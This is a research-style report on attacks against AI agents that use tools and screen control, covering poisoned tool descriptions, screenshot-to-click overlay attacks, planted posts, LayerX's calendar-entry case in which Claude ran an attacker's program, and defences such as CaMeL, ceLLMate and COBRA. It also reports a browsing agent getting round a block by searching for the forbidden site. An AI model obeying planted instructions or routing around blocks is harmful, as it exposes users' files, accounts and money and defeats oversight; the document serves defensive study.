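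Yang and colleagues also tested two defences, MCIP-Guardian and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks, which on average worked less than 30 percent of the time. They chose the 11 attacks in these trials because at least one defence had shown some ability to detect them, so the defences might do worse on the full set.

Newer research makes the attacks more systematic. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automates the creation of poisoned descriptions, which Wang and colleagues had named as a next step. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests MCP clients with four increasingly sophisticated attacks, the first of which uses hidden arguments to attempt unauthorised access to files. Defences that stop MCPTox's fixed set of cases may still fail against attacks tuned to get past those defences.

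### The gap between screenshot and click

After an agent takes a screenshot, the screen can change while the model is working out where to click. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program acts on the result of a check that has since gone out of date.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between an agent capturing the screen and acting on it. Across ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A new window can appear in a few hundredths of a second, so an attacker has time to change what is under the mouse pointer before the agent clicks.

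Xu defines the failure in terms of the coordinates the model has chosen, *c*:

```text
When the agent takes the screenshot:
    c lies inside the element the agent means to click

When the agent clicks:
    c lies inside a different element, which the attacker controls
```

The model read a genuine screen and chose the correct point, so training it to resist planted instructions would not help.

The attack depends on the strong assumption that the attacker already runs code in the user's desktop session, perhaps through a malicious app, a browser extension or a compromised software library. The code needs no administrator rights, and it can't alter the agent or its connection to the model. But such a program can often read the user's files or simulate mouse clicks without any agent. The agent is most useful to the attacker when it can reach accounts that the program can't, or when the attacker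 wants the harmful action to look like the agent's own.

Xu tested three ways of changing the screen, each one second after the screenshot:

- A window covers the whole screen, so that a click anywhere lands in it. Smaller banners and dialogs never caught the click.
- A window that was invisible in the screenshot appears on top of the button the agent is about to press.
- A transparent layer appears over a web page. The agent presses "Place Order" on a test shop's page, and the browser sends the order form to the attacker's address.

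| Change to the screen | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3.6-plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window over the whole screen | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden window over the button | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Transparent layer on the page | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

Xu had placed the hidden window where Claude usually clicks, and Qwen3.6-plus avoided it only by clicking a few pixels below its edge. Xu expects that an attacker who knew where Qwen clicks could move the window and succeed close to 100 percent of the time.

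### Checking the screen again before the click

All three attacks work because the agent doesn't check, at the moment of the click, that its target is still there. Xu's defence adds this check without changing the model. Immediately before each click, it takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click with the same square in the old screenshot.
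2. It compares the rest of the screen and blocks the click if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels have changed.
3. It looks for new windows with suspicious words in their titles, such as "security" or "warning".

The check takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude as the agent, the check blocked all 180 attacks that used windows or overlays. It blocked nothing in 30 trials without an attack.

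Thirty trials on a quiet desktop are too few to show how often the check would interrupt ordinary work. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2 percent is about 64 by 64 pixels. A small video or a new chat message could change more than that and stop the agent. The check also can't catch changes in the short gap between the second screenshot and the click.

The defence failed against the transparent layer because both screenshots looked the same. It blocked only one of 45 attempts, because of an unrelated animation in the browser. Xu suggests also checking the page's underlying structure. The layout guard in Hybrid Computer Use should detect a window that suddenly covers a button, but not a transparent layer inside the page.

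A tool call is safer in this respect because the request identifies the target. A call to `approve_invoice` for invoice 4471 refers to that invoice whatever is on the screen. The invoice could still change after the agent has read it, for example if the printing firm raises the amount. If the call includes the amount, the server can compare it with the current amount and refuse the call if they differ.

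### Text and images that other users post

An attacker can influence what an agent sees without a program on the user's computer, because many sites let anyone post a review or comment. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this on mobile phones, where agents often work only from screenshots. Such an agent can't reliably distinguish the app's own labels and buttons from text another user wrote.

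Guo and colleagues started with 96 screenshots from ten popular apps. Their software located the places where ordinary users can post, a language model wrote misleading text to suit each place, and an image editor drew the text in the app's style. Filtering left 1,111 altered screenshots covering 11 attacker goals. In each test, an agent received one screenshot and a harmless task, and proposed a single action. The attack succeeded if the agent proposed the attacker's action.

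Attacks succeeded against all five agents, at rates of 30.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 28.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, 28.6 percent for GLM-4.5V, 25.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B and 23.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers did not test models built specifically for screen control.

The app affected attack success more than the model did. Averaged over the five agents, attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time on Amazon, 35 percent on X, and 30 percent on Facebook and Temu. The lowest rates were 21 percent on WhatsApp and 20 percent on TikTok. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to how much of the screen other users can fill. Amazon's figure is less certain than the others because it rests on only 59 screenshots and seven of the 11 goals, so some of the difference may come from which goals the researchers could test there.

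The attacker's goal mattered most.

| Attacker's goal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the agent wait, swipe, type an answer or open an outside link | Highest, up to 88% |
| Make it tap another item, follow an account, enable a permission or end the task early | 17–26% |
| Make it go back, press and hold, or enter the attacker's text | Lowest |

Guo and colleagues think the first group works best because a request to wait or continue reads like ordinary guidance. The 88 percent is GPT-4o-mini's rate for waiting, which wastes time but may do little other harm. Enabling a permission could expose private data, and agents did that much less often. An agent's average rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of serious damage.

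The researchers didn't run the same tasks on unaltered screenshots, so some of the attack's successes may be ordinary errors. They deliberately made the tasks vague, so that the altered text was one of several sensible things to tap, and they argue that this separates the effect of the attack from ordinary trouble in reading the screen. But vagueness also makes it more likely that an agent would have tapped the same place without an attack. Each test ends after one action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and recovered.

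Filtering out screens that look fake offers little protection. In a sample of 200 screenshots, how realistic an altered screen looked had almost no correlation with whether the attack worked (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). When Guo and colleagues asked a model to identify altered screenshots, it flagged 58.7 percent of them but also 36.5 percent of the genuine ones, so an agent relying on it would stop far too often.

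Users can also attack agents by uploading images with slight pixel changes meant to escape human notice. Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the image would stay in roughly the same place on the page. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that those attacks succeeded only about 4 to 11 percent of the time on average when the image's position and surroundings varied, as they would on a real shopping site or social network. The paper's own method, designed for changing pages, had average success rates between 17 and 50 percent against four open models.

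To make such an image, the attacker needs access to the model's internal workings, which is normally possible only with open models. Images made for one model sometimes worked on closely related models, but never between the Qwen2-VL family and LLaVA, which has a different design. By contrast, the text in MIRAGE requires no knowledge of the model.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added misleading icons to 885 screenshots. The icons look harmless and contain no malicious instruction, so a filter that searches for one won't catch them. When the attacker had up to 15 attempts per case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed its target in about 22 percent of cases and clicked a planted icon in about 15 percent. After three attempts, the miss rate was 7 percent. The attacker must also be able to place icons almost anywhere on the screen, which an ordinary user of a site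 usually can't do.

### Who has to be dishonest

| Attack | Dishonest party | What that party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned or changed tool description | A tool supplier, or someone who has taken over its server | A user who connects the server |
| Misleading text in a post | Another user of the site | An ordinary account |
| Altered image in a post | Another user of the site | An ordinary account and access to the model's internals |
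| Change between screenshot and click | Software on the same machine | Code running in the user's session |

Posting text is the easiest of these attacks because an account is usually free and any agent that opens the page may read the post. A tool supplier first has to persuade someone to connect its server, but the tool's description can then influence every task for which the host loads it. Getting a program onto the user's machine is harder still, but a dishonest website can avoid the need for one by changing its own page after the agent takes a screenshot.

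An agent that uses tools instead of the screen still faces risk from other users, because a connector that reads reviews or email returns the same strangers' text without the surrounding page. Tool suppliers can also remain a risk when a hybrid agent uses the screen, since its input may include every tool description while it clicks. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that the agent may read those descriptions before it visits any website. To protect a task from a supplier it doesn't trust, the host has to leave that supplier's descriptions out of the input.

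The attack success rates don't show which route is safer, because MCPTox and MIRAGE differ in the attacker's position, the tasks and the rules for counting a success. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 61.8 percent for tools in MCPTox and 30.2 percent for the screen in MIRAGE. For an attack to succeed in MCPTox, the model has to misuse a legitimate tool, for example to read a private key, whereas in MIRAGE it may only have to wait.

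None of these studies ran matched attacks on one agent through both tool calls and screen control, so their success rates can't be ranked. A fair comparison would use the same agent and the same harmful result, such as the approval of a fraudulent invoice. Researchers would plant the same false claim in a tool description and on the screen, allow the same number of attempts, and leave the host's permission checks on for both. They would also need to account for how easily an attacker could alter the description or the screen, because an attack that rarely works can still do more damage if anyone with an account can try it.

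## The calendar entry that led to code running on a user's computer

An agent can do serious harm through tools that nobody has tampered with. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that an entry in a user's Google Calendar could lead Claude to run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The calendar connector and the extension that ran the program both worked as designed.

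### From an invitation to a running program

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They resemble Chrome's add-ons, which run in a sandbox that separates them from the rest of the computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* explains that Claude's extensions have no sandbox, so they can read files, run system commands, use stored credentials and change operating system settings.

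As the Model Context Protocol documentation notes, the extensions have the rights of the user's account, like any local server. LayerX describes this less precisely as full system privileges.

Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, describes a test with the calendar connector and Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions, neither hidden nor disguised, to fetch a program and run it. Claude carried them out through Desktop Commander, and no confirmation prompt appeared.

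LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the event or click on anything. The attack starts only when she asks Claude to deal with her calendar.

### Where a check could have stood

The calendar entry crossed four trust boundaries, which are points where text or a request passes from someone with little authority to a component with more.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Possible check |
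|---|---|---|
| From a stranger to the user's calendar | An invitation | The calendar hides invitations from unknown senders until the user accepts them |
| From the calendar to the model | The text of the event | The host marks the text as written by an outsider |
| From the model to the extension | A proposed command | The host shows the user the command and asks her |
| From the extension to the operating system | A running program | A sandbox limits the files and networks the program can reach |

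Marking the text helps only if the model acts on the mark. The user's request was also too vague to expose the attack. If a user asks an agent to approve invoice 4471 and planted text contains a request for a second invoice, a careful model or host can notice the conflict. Here "it" could refer to anything in the calendar, so the planted instructions supplied the missing detail. Paz says a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling conflicts, but ordinary code lacks that common sense.

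The host had the best opportunity to stop the attack. It had just received text from a service that outsiders can add to, and the model then proposed a command that would run with the user's full rights. Software can detect that sequence without understanding the calendar event or the command. A sandbox would not have stopped the command from running, but it could have kept the program away from the user's files.

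### A score of 10 out of 10

LayerX rated the flaw 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. Paz assigned the score himself and told Infosecurity Magazine that he had used versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard.

*Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by the agent governance company Geordie AI, suggests a score of 7.6 to 8.0 instead. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker elsewhere can run programs on the victim's machine.) Claude Desktop can't execute code when first installed. The user has to connect her calendar, install a tool that runs commands, give both permission, and then ask Claude to act on her events. Geordie AI contrasts this with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library that also scored 10. An attacker could exploit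 Log4Shell just by sending a request to a vulnerable server.

The lower range is more convincing than the maximum, because an attack can score 10 under CVSS only if it needs nothing from the user. But Geordie AI doesn't show how it calculated its figure, and a score in that range still counts as high. The count of 10,000 users is also hard to interpret, since LayerX doesn't say how many people had both a calendar connector and an extension that runs commands.

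### Anthropic's reasons and LayerX's answer

Anthropic declined to change the behaviour. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks the company commits to defending against. It said Claude Desktop's MCP integration is a tool for local development, and that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

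In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that the user's configuration and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. She also said that prompt injection affects all language models and that Anthropic is working on it. In The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, LayerX says that Anthropic had a further reason for its position: a fix would limit Claude's freedom to combine tools.

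Paz replied that AI companies need deep access to people's data to make their products useful, yet don't consider themselves responsible when something goes wrong. He wants a "shared responsibility" model that sets out who must secure each part. He also told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which he had tested, ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. He gave no figures for that comparison, and LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in the result.

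Outside experts disagreed about whether Anthropic could have done more. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that chaining actions together is the purpose of an agent and that companies should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber answered that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped the extensions without one.

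### Whether installing two tools means consenting to the pair

Anthropic's argument is strongest for the extension that runs commands. *Claude Desktop*, a third-party guide, says users can give an extension's tools the same three settings that administrators can give connectors. If the user had required approval for Desktop Commander, Claude would have had to show her the proposed command before running it. Someone who turns that prompt off gives up the chance to inspect any command before it runs, wherever it came from.

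Each approval setting covers one tool and doesn't refer to the others. Suppose a programmer lets Claude read her calendar without asking, because reading appointments does no harm. A month later she installs Desktop Commander and turns off its approval prompts too, because she is tired of approving every step of her own projects. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the second makes the first riskier, because anyone who can send her an invitation can now put text in front of an agent that runs commands without asking.

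She can't realistically predict all such effects. If the output of any tool can influence a call to any other, *n* tools give *n* × (*n* − 1) possible connections. Five tools give 20, ten give 90, and the 50 extensions in LayerX's report would give 2,450, not counting chains of three or more. In a separate advisory, Geordie AI notes that one-click installation makes it easy to accumulate extensions without a security review.

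The comparison with third-party software is also weaker than it seems. A user can have a calendar program and a command line on the same computer without either passing text to the other. If the calendar program began to run commands found in invitations, most people would blame the calendar program, even though the user had installed the command line. In Claude Desktop, the model makes the connection between the calendar and the command line, and the host carries it out.

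A user who installs both extensions therefore consents to what each can do at her request, but not to a stranger using one to control the other, unless she knows this can happen. A security engineer who understands prompt injection and still turns off the approval prompts has arguably accepted that risk, but someone who clicked "Install" twice in a marketplace probably hasn't.

Geordie AI defends Anthropic by arguing that the flaw is hard to fix. It says that preventing Claude from chaining tools would remove much of the product's value, separating the tools' privileges would break legitimate work, and nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection. These objections apply less to a narrower rule that requires the user's approval whenever a command follows text from an outsider. Most chains would be unaffected, but agents read outside text constantly, so a busy user might see many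 approval requests and start accepting them out of habit.

### What has changed since February

Some controls already existed. A December 2025 copy of an Anthropic support page describes an allowlist that lets an organisation restrict its staff to approved extensions. The list was off by default, so everyone could install any extension in the registry until an owner switched it on.

By July 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation for managed Model Context Protocol servers in the desktop app, administrators could lock each tool's permission setting and restrict the extensions that users add themselves. They can use the locks to require approval for every command. But each lock applies to a single tool, so administrators can't use them to set a rule such as "run commands freely, except after reading the calendar".

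Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, notes that the potential damage from an agent grows as its access expands. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company now argues for fixed limits on files, networks and code execution instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's examples, that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the model does.

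That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the reply to LayerX, which relied on the user's permissions and left the extensions without a sandbox. Willison describes the post as covering Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, so the post doesn't show that Anthropic has applied the same limits to desktop extensions. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes another case of the same underlying problem, in which a browser extension could use Dispatch, a feature Anthropic is retiring, to make Claude Desktop run code.

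Users can reduce the risk by keeping the tool that runs commands disconnected while Claude works on mail or calendars. They can also run Claude Desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. Geordie AI points out that a virtual machine protects the user's computer but not the data in connected accounts, which the agent can still reach.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

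In the calendar case, both tools worked as designed. Programming mistakes can make a combination of tools more dangerous, as the security company Cyata found in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's reference MCP server for Git. Git records every change to a folder of files, called a repository. Other developers use a reference server as a model and may copy its mistakes.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three missing checks. The severity scores for two of them come from The Hacker News (2026), and the details of the third come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a notice in a Spanish vulnerability database.

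| Flaw | What the server failed to check | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4 | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Whether the agent may create a repository in this folder | – | Medium | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether an argument contains an option that changes what Git does | 8.1 | 6.4 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the folder in the call is the one the user configured | 7.1 | 6.3 | 2025.12.18 |

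The attacker in this case can be anyone who can write text that a programmer's agent will read, such as a project's README file or a bug report. The programmer may only have asked for a summary. If the model follows instructions planted in the text, it calls the Git server with arguments that the attacker chose. The programmer had configured the server to work in a particular repository, but the server never checked the folder named in the call against that setting.

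With the Git server alone, an attacker could delete files or bring private ones into the model's input, but running code required a second tool. Git can start other programs as part of its normal work if a repository's settings specify them. The Git server couldn't write those settings. Anthropic's file-system server could, though it couldn't run anything itself. An attacker could therefore run code through an agent that had both, and many programming tools already include their own way of writing files. Techzine observes that the flaws would have interested attackers much less individually.

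The risk from an attacker reading private files also depends on the agent's other tools. Cyata says the flaws gave an attacker no direct way to send the files out, but an agent that can also send email or post comments might provide one.

Cyata first reported the missing folder check on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, so no fix followed. The researchers looked for a more serious consequence and sent a second report on 6 July that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it in September. The version that removed the tool for creating repositories is dated September, and Anthropic fixed the other two flaws in December. A flaw that looks minor in one server may deserve higher priority because of what usually runs beside that server.

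These flaws had a straightforward fix, unlike the behaviour LayerX reported. The Git server can check a folder against its own settings regardless of why the model requested it. Cyata still advises users to audit which servers run together, as well as install the update.

### How a web page reached a local service

Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which the model didn't have to choose a dangerous tool. The company's security researchers found it in AutoGen Studio, a program for building experimental agents with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework, and called it AutoJack.

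AutoGen Studio runs on the developer's computer and accepts connections at localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Developers often treat localhost as safe because outsiders can't connect to it directly. A browsing agent on the same machine weakens that assumption because it loads strangers' web pages and runs their scripts locally.

The service that connected AutoGen Studio to MCP servers had three weaknesses:

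- It judged connections by the web address they appeared to come from, and accepted the computer's own. Microsoft says that a local agent's browser passes this check. Its explanation is incomplete, since browsers normally report the address of the page and not of the machine they run on.
- The program's login check skipped this service on the assumption that the service would do its own. It didn't, so turning on logins protected other parts of AutoGen Studio but not this one.
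- The service took the command for starting an MCP server from the connection request and ran it without checking that the program was an MCP server. This is the danger behind the STDIO dispute.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent opened the page in its browser, and a script on the page connected to the local service, which ran the attacker's command under the developer's account. Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy.

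The model proposed opening a page, as the user had asked, but never proposed the command, so a permission prompt for the agent's tool calls would have shown nothing suspicious. A model trained to ignore planted instructions would have been no safer once the page had loaded. Microsoft says its prompt injection filter may catch text that lures an agent to a hostile page but doesn't intercept the script that runs there.

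Few people were exposed, because the vulnerable service never appeared in a version published on the Python Package Index, where most users get such software. It affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main source code before the fix. The fixed program stores the server's settings itself, so a connection can no longer supply a command, and it applies the login check to MCP connections. For other agent software, Microsoft recommends requiring a login even on localhost, limiting which programs can start as MCP servers, and running the agent's browser under a different account from the developer's.

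### Why a review of each tool misses the danger

| Case | Who supplied the harmful content | What let it in | What could run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Someone who sent an invitation | Calendar connector | Desktop Commander |
| Git server | Someone who wrote text in a project | The agent's reading of the project | Git server with a tool that writes files |
| AutoJack | The owner of a web page | The agent's browser | Local service that starts MCP servers |

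A reviewer could reasonably approve a calendar connector that only reads appointments, or a command tool for a programmer who gives all the instructions herself. Neither approval is valid once an agent has both tools, because the agent could read a stranger's instructions in a calendar entry and follow them by running commands on the computer.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro told The Decoder that an agent should use at most two of four capabilities at once: communicating with the outside, accessing sensitive data, processing untrusted content, and long-term storage. This rule would have prohibited LayerX's setup, but it is very strict. A tool that can run any command usually exceeds the limit even without a calendar, because it can send data, read private files and store information. Schneider acknowledges that agents often use all four because this makes them more useful.

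Reviewers of ordinary software can inspect the connection between two programs because a programmer wrote it. In the calendar and Git cases, the model created the connection only when it read one tool's output and chose another tool. The same two extensions might work together safely for months, until an invitation arrives and the user asks Claude to deal with it. To catch this, the host has to check the second call when the model proposes it and identify where the text behind that call came from. Some defences therefore track data as it moves between tools.

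## STEER-Bench and COBRA, an attack on planned choices and a defence

In the calendar attack, the model that read the stranger's text also chose the next tool. A host can prevent this by having one model plan the agent's actions before it sees any outside text. This works well for tool calls but leaves a security gap in screen control, because the plan has to include choices that depend on what the screen shows, which attackers can influence.

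Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of tests for attacks on such choices, and COBRA, a defence against them.

### A planner that never sees outside text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees emails, web pages or other outside text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries out the actions and passes data between the two models.

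Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The planner sends the controller instructions to fetch the email and store it as `VAR1`, have the quarantined model summarise `VAR1` and store the summary as `VAR2`, and show her `VAR2`. The planner handles only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but can't make the agent send or delete anything.

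Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also can't handle tasks whose steps are known only from the outside text, such as the request in LayerX's test to check the calendar and "take care of it". Without the calendar's contents, the planner can't plan the steps, so it would have to ask the user.

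CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops the idea further. Its planner writes a complete program before the agent reads anything, and an interpreter made of ordinary code runs it. This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that the plan fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, and outside text can't add to them.

### Why screen work needs branches

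A planner can often write tool calls as a short list of steps, because each tool's output is roughly predictable. With screen control, the planner can't predict whether a browser will already be open, whether the site will require a login, or whether a cookie notice will cover the button.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first dual-model system for screen control. Its planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. When the program runs, the quarantined model describes the screen, and a second call to a quarantined model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "the login page is open". The result determines which branch the interpreter takes.

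Plans for screen control are much longer as a result. The table compares them with plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool calls such as `send_email`.

| Average per plan | Tool calls (AgentDojo) | Screen, basic instructions | Screen, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Function calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that don't run, but they are useful. With three attempts per task, the full system completed 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 11 for the basic version.

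Foerster and colleagues say their design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts at each of 109 tasks. On the first attempt, the figure was 28 percent.

The branches also make a new attack possible, called branch steering, in which the attacker supplies false data that leads the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, most plans for web tasks include a step that finds a cookie notice and clicks to dismiss it. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could attract that click and take the agent to the advertiser's site. The agent followed its plan exactly, but nothing had checked that the notice belonged to the site.

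The researchers tried two extra checks, but attacks got past both. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and the other used a second model to confirm the first model's reading of the page. The first check can fail because an advertiser can control both a banner's picture and the structure behind it, so the two can match and both be false. Making the second model stricter also made it block legitimate pages.

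### A purchase with a $50 limit

Zingrillo and colleagues use the condition "if the displayed price is at most $50" to explain how a plan branches. Suppose the user asks for a kettle at that price. Her planner might write this:

```text
price = read_screen("price of the kettle", type = number)

if price <= 50:
    place the order
else:
    tell the user the price
```

The user intended both branches, and neither contains a malicious instruction. Suppose the kettle costs $80, but a seller's advertisement beside it displays $40 in the same style. The quarantined model reads $40, the interpreter correctly finds that 40 is less than 50, and the agent orders the kettle for $80.

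The agent still has control-flow integrity because ordering was in the plan. However, it lacks data-flow integrity, which requires that outside data cannot determine which permitted branch runs or set the important values in the agent's actions.

Taken literally, that definition would rule out the whole purchase, because the user wants the agent to decide whether to buy based on the price on the shop's page, which is outside data. COBRA offers a more modest protection, which lets the page influence the choice only within limits that the planner set before the agent opened it. In this example, the order must carry the same price that the agent used to choose the branch.

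| Actual price | Price the model reads | Price in the order request | Plan alone | Plan with COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $40 | Buys | Buys |
| $80 | $80 | No order | Reports the price | Reports the price |
| $80 | $40 | $80 | Buys for $80 | Blocks the order |
| $80 | $40 | None, only an item number | Buys for $80 | Can't check the price |

A false price can also stop the agent from buying. If a competitor makes a $40 kettle appear to cost $80, the agent reports the wrong price and sends no order, so COBRA has no request to block. The user loses less than in the third row, but the attacker has still chosen which branch the agent takes.

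### Checking requests instead of clicks

A click's coordinates don't reveal the operation it will cause, so COBRA can't check a click against the plan from its coordinates alone. Blocking particular actions in the browser doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a browsing agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

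The ceLLMate system inspects the HTTP requests that leave the browser. An agent can reach a shop's order button in many ways, but placing the order normally sends the same kind of request. To recognise that request, ceLLMate needs an agent sitemap, a file that lists and names the site's security-relevant requests. In the example for Amazon, opening the cart is `ViewCart` and submitting an order is `PlaceOrder`. A rule can then allow `ViewCart` freely and `PlaceOrder` only up to $50.

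The request doesn't include the total shown on Amazon's checkout page, so ceLLMate reads it from a place on the page that the site description specifies. A review or advertisement elsewhere on the page can't easily change the text there, so the total is harder to fake than one a model reads from a screenshot. A $50 limit would still allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

In ceLLMate, a language model chooses from ready-made rules at the start of each task. The three models that Meng and colleagues tested chose the right rules for at least 94 percent of tasks. On shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, they got both the rules and the values right 81 to 97 percent of the time. ceLLMate would enforce a wrong limit as strictly as a right one, so it shows the user the rules and values and waits for approval.

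In a trial on GitLab, the researchers wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacks, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. The user's task allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. It would not have blocked an attack that used a permitted action, such as posting an abusive comment. In a separate test, ceLLMate added 7 to 15 percent to page-loading times.

These permissions apply for the whole task. If the agent may both read reviews and place an order, a planted review can lead it to order at the wrong moment. COBRA adds a plan so that each permission applies only in the branch that needs it.

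### How COBRA runs a task

1. **Approved descriptions.** The user approves the site descriptions and MCP tool definitions that the planner may use. COBRA pins each one with a hash, so any later change needs her approval again.
2. **Plan.** The planner writes a program from her request and those descriptions. If an important value is missing, such as the account to pay, COBRA asks her for it now. Outside text can't trigger such a question later.
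3. **Constraints.** Ordinary code finds every branch in the program. The planner then lists the sites, operations, tools and values that each branch may use. After this, nothing in the plan changes.
4. **Reading the screen.** The interpreter runs the program and asks the quarantined model for values in a fixed format, such as a number for a price. If the model can't see the value, it must report that instead of guessing.
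5. **Checking the values.** A component called the Branch Resolution Hub puts the values into the constraints and checks whether the proposed action satisfies them. A nested branch inherits the limits of the branches around it. When the program leaves a branch, its permissions end.
6. **Checking what leaves.** One proxy, a program that requests have to pass through, inspects HTTP requests, and another inspects MCP calls. Both apply the constraints of the current branch. The MCP proxy also checks that the call goes to the approved server and that the tool's definition hasn't changed.

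In the kettle example, the branch for buying allows an order at the shop for $40, the price the model read. If the outgoing request contains $80, the HTTP proxy blocks it. COBRA also blocks a request if a value is missing or has the wrong type.

The checks in the last two steps are ordinary code, but a language model writes the constraints. If the planner leaves out a price limit, the proxies have no limit to apply. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the approved description was accurate. Many users would struggle to review a long list of technical operations.

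### When a tool call fails

In COBRA, the plan specifies what happens when an MCP call fails, whereas Anthropic's guides don't specify what Cowork does when a connector fails. COBRA's planner can write both MCP calls and screen steps into the program, often with the call first and the screen steps used to check the result or recover from an error. If the call returns an error, the interpreter continues with the screen steps written for that case.

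A refusal also returns an error, so an agent can switch to the screen when its tool call is blocked. To keep the agent from bypassing the refusal this way, COBRA applies the current branch's constraints to both routes. If the constraints limit `approve_invoice` to 2,000 euros, the HTTP proxy should apply the same limit to the request that the "Approve" button sends.

The HTTP proxy can do this only if it can recognise the operation and find the amount. Without an approved site description, it checks only whether the request goes to a permitted site, such as the accounting site. Even with a description, the request may contain the invoice number but no amount, as with invoice 4471 earlier. The limit on a tool call can therefore be stricter than the limit on the matching button, because MCP tools always come with a definition and websites seldom publish one for agents.

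### What STEER-Bench measures

STEER-Bench has 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's medication dose. Some tasks appear with several kinds of attack, which makes 199 attack cases. Another 138 runs contain no attack and test whether the defence blocks legitimate work.

Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA with two other agents:

- An ordinary agent used one small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to read the screen and choose each action.
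- The dual-model system by Foerster and colleagues used GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS to read the screen.

Attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against the ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against the dual-model system. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. The two other agents could attempt only 74 of the cases, because they can't use MCP or approve descriptions, so their rates and COBRA's come from different sets of tests.

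The researchers also ran each attack against COBRA with one protection switched off.

| What the attack exploits | Cases | COBRA without the matching protection | Earlier dual-model system | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false value in a web request | 26 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| A request to the wrong site or address | 24 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| A forbidden tool or argument | 15 | 67% | – | – |
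| A move between HTTP and MCP | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A value from an untrusted source | 33 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| A changed site or tool description | 5 | 80% | – | – |
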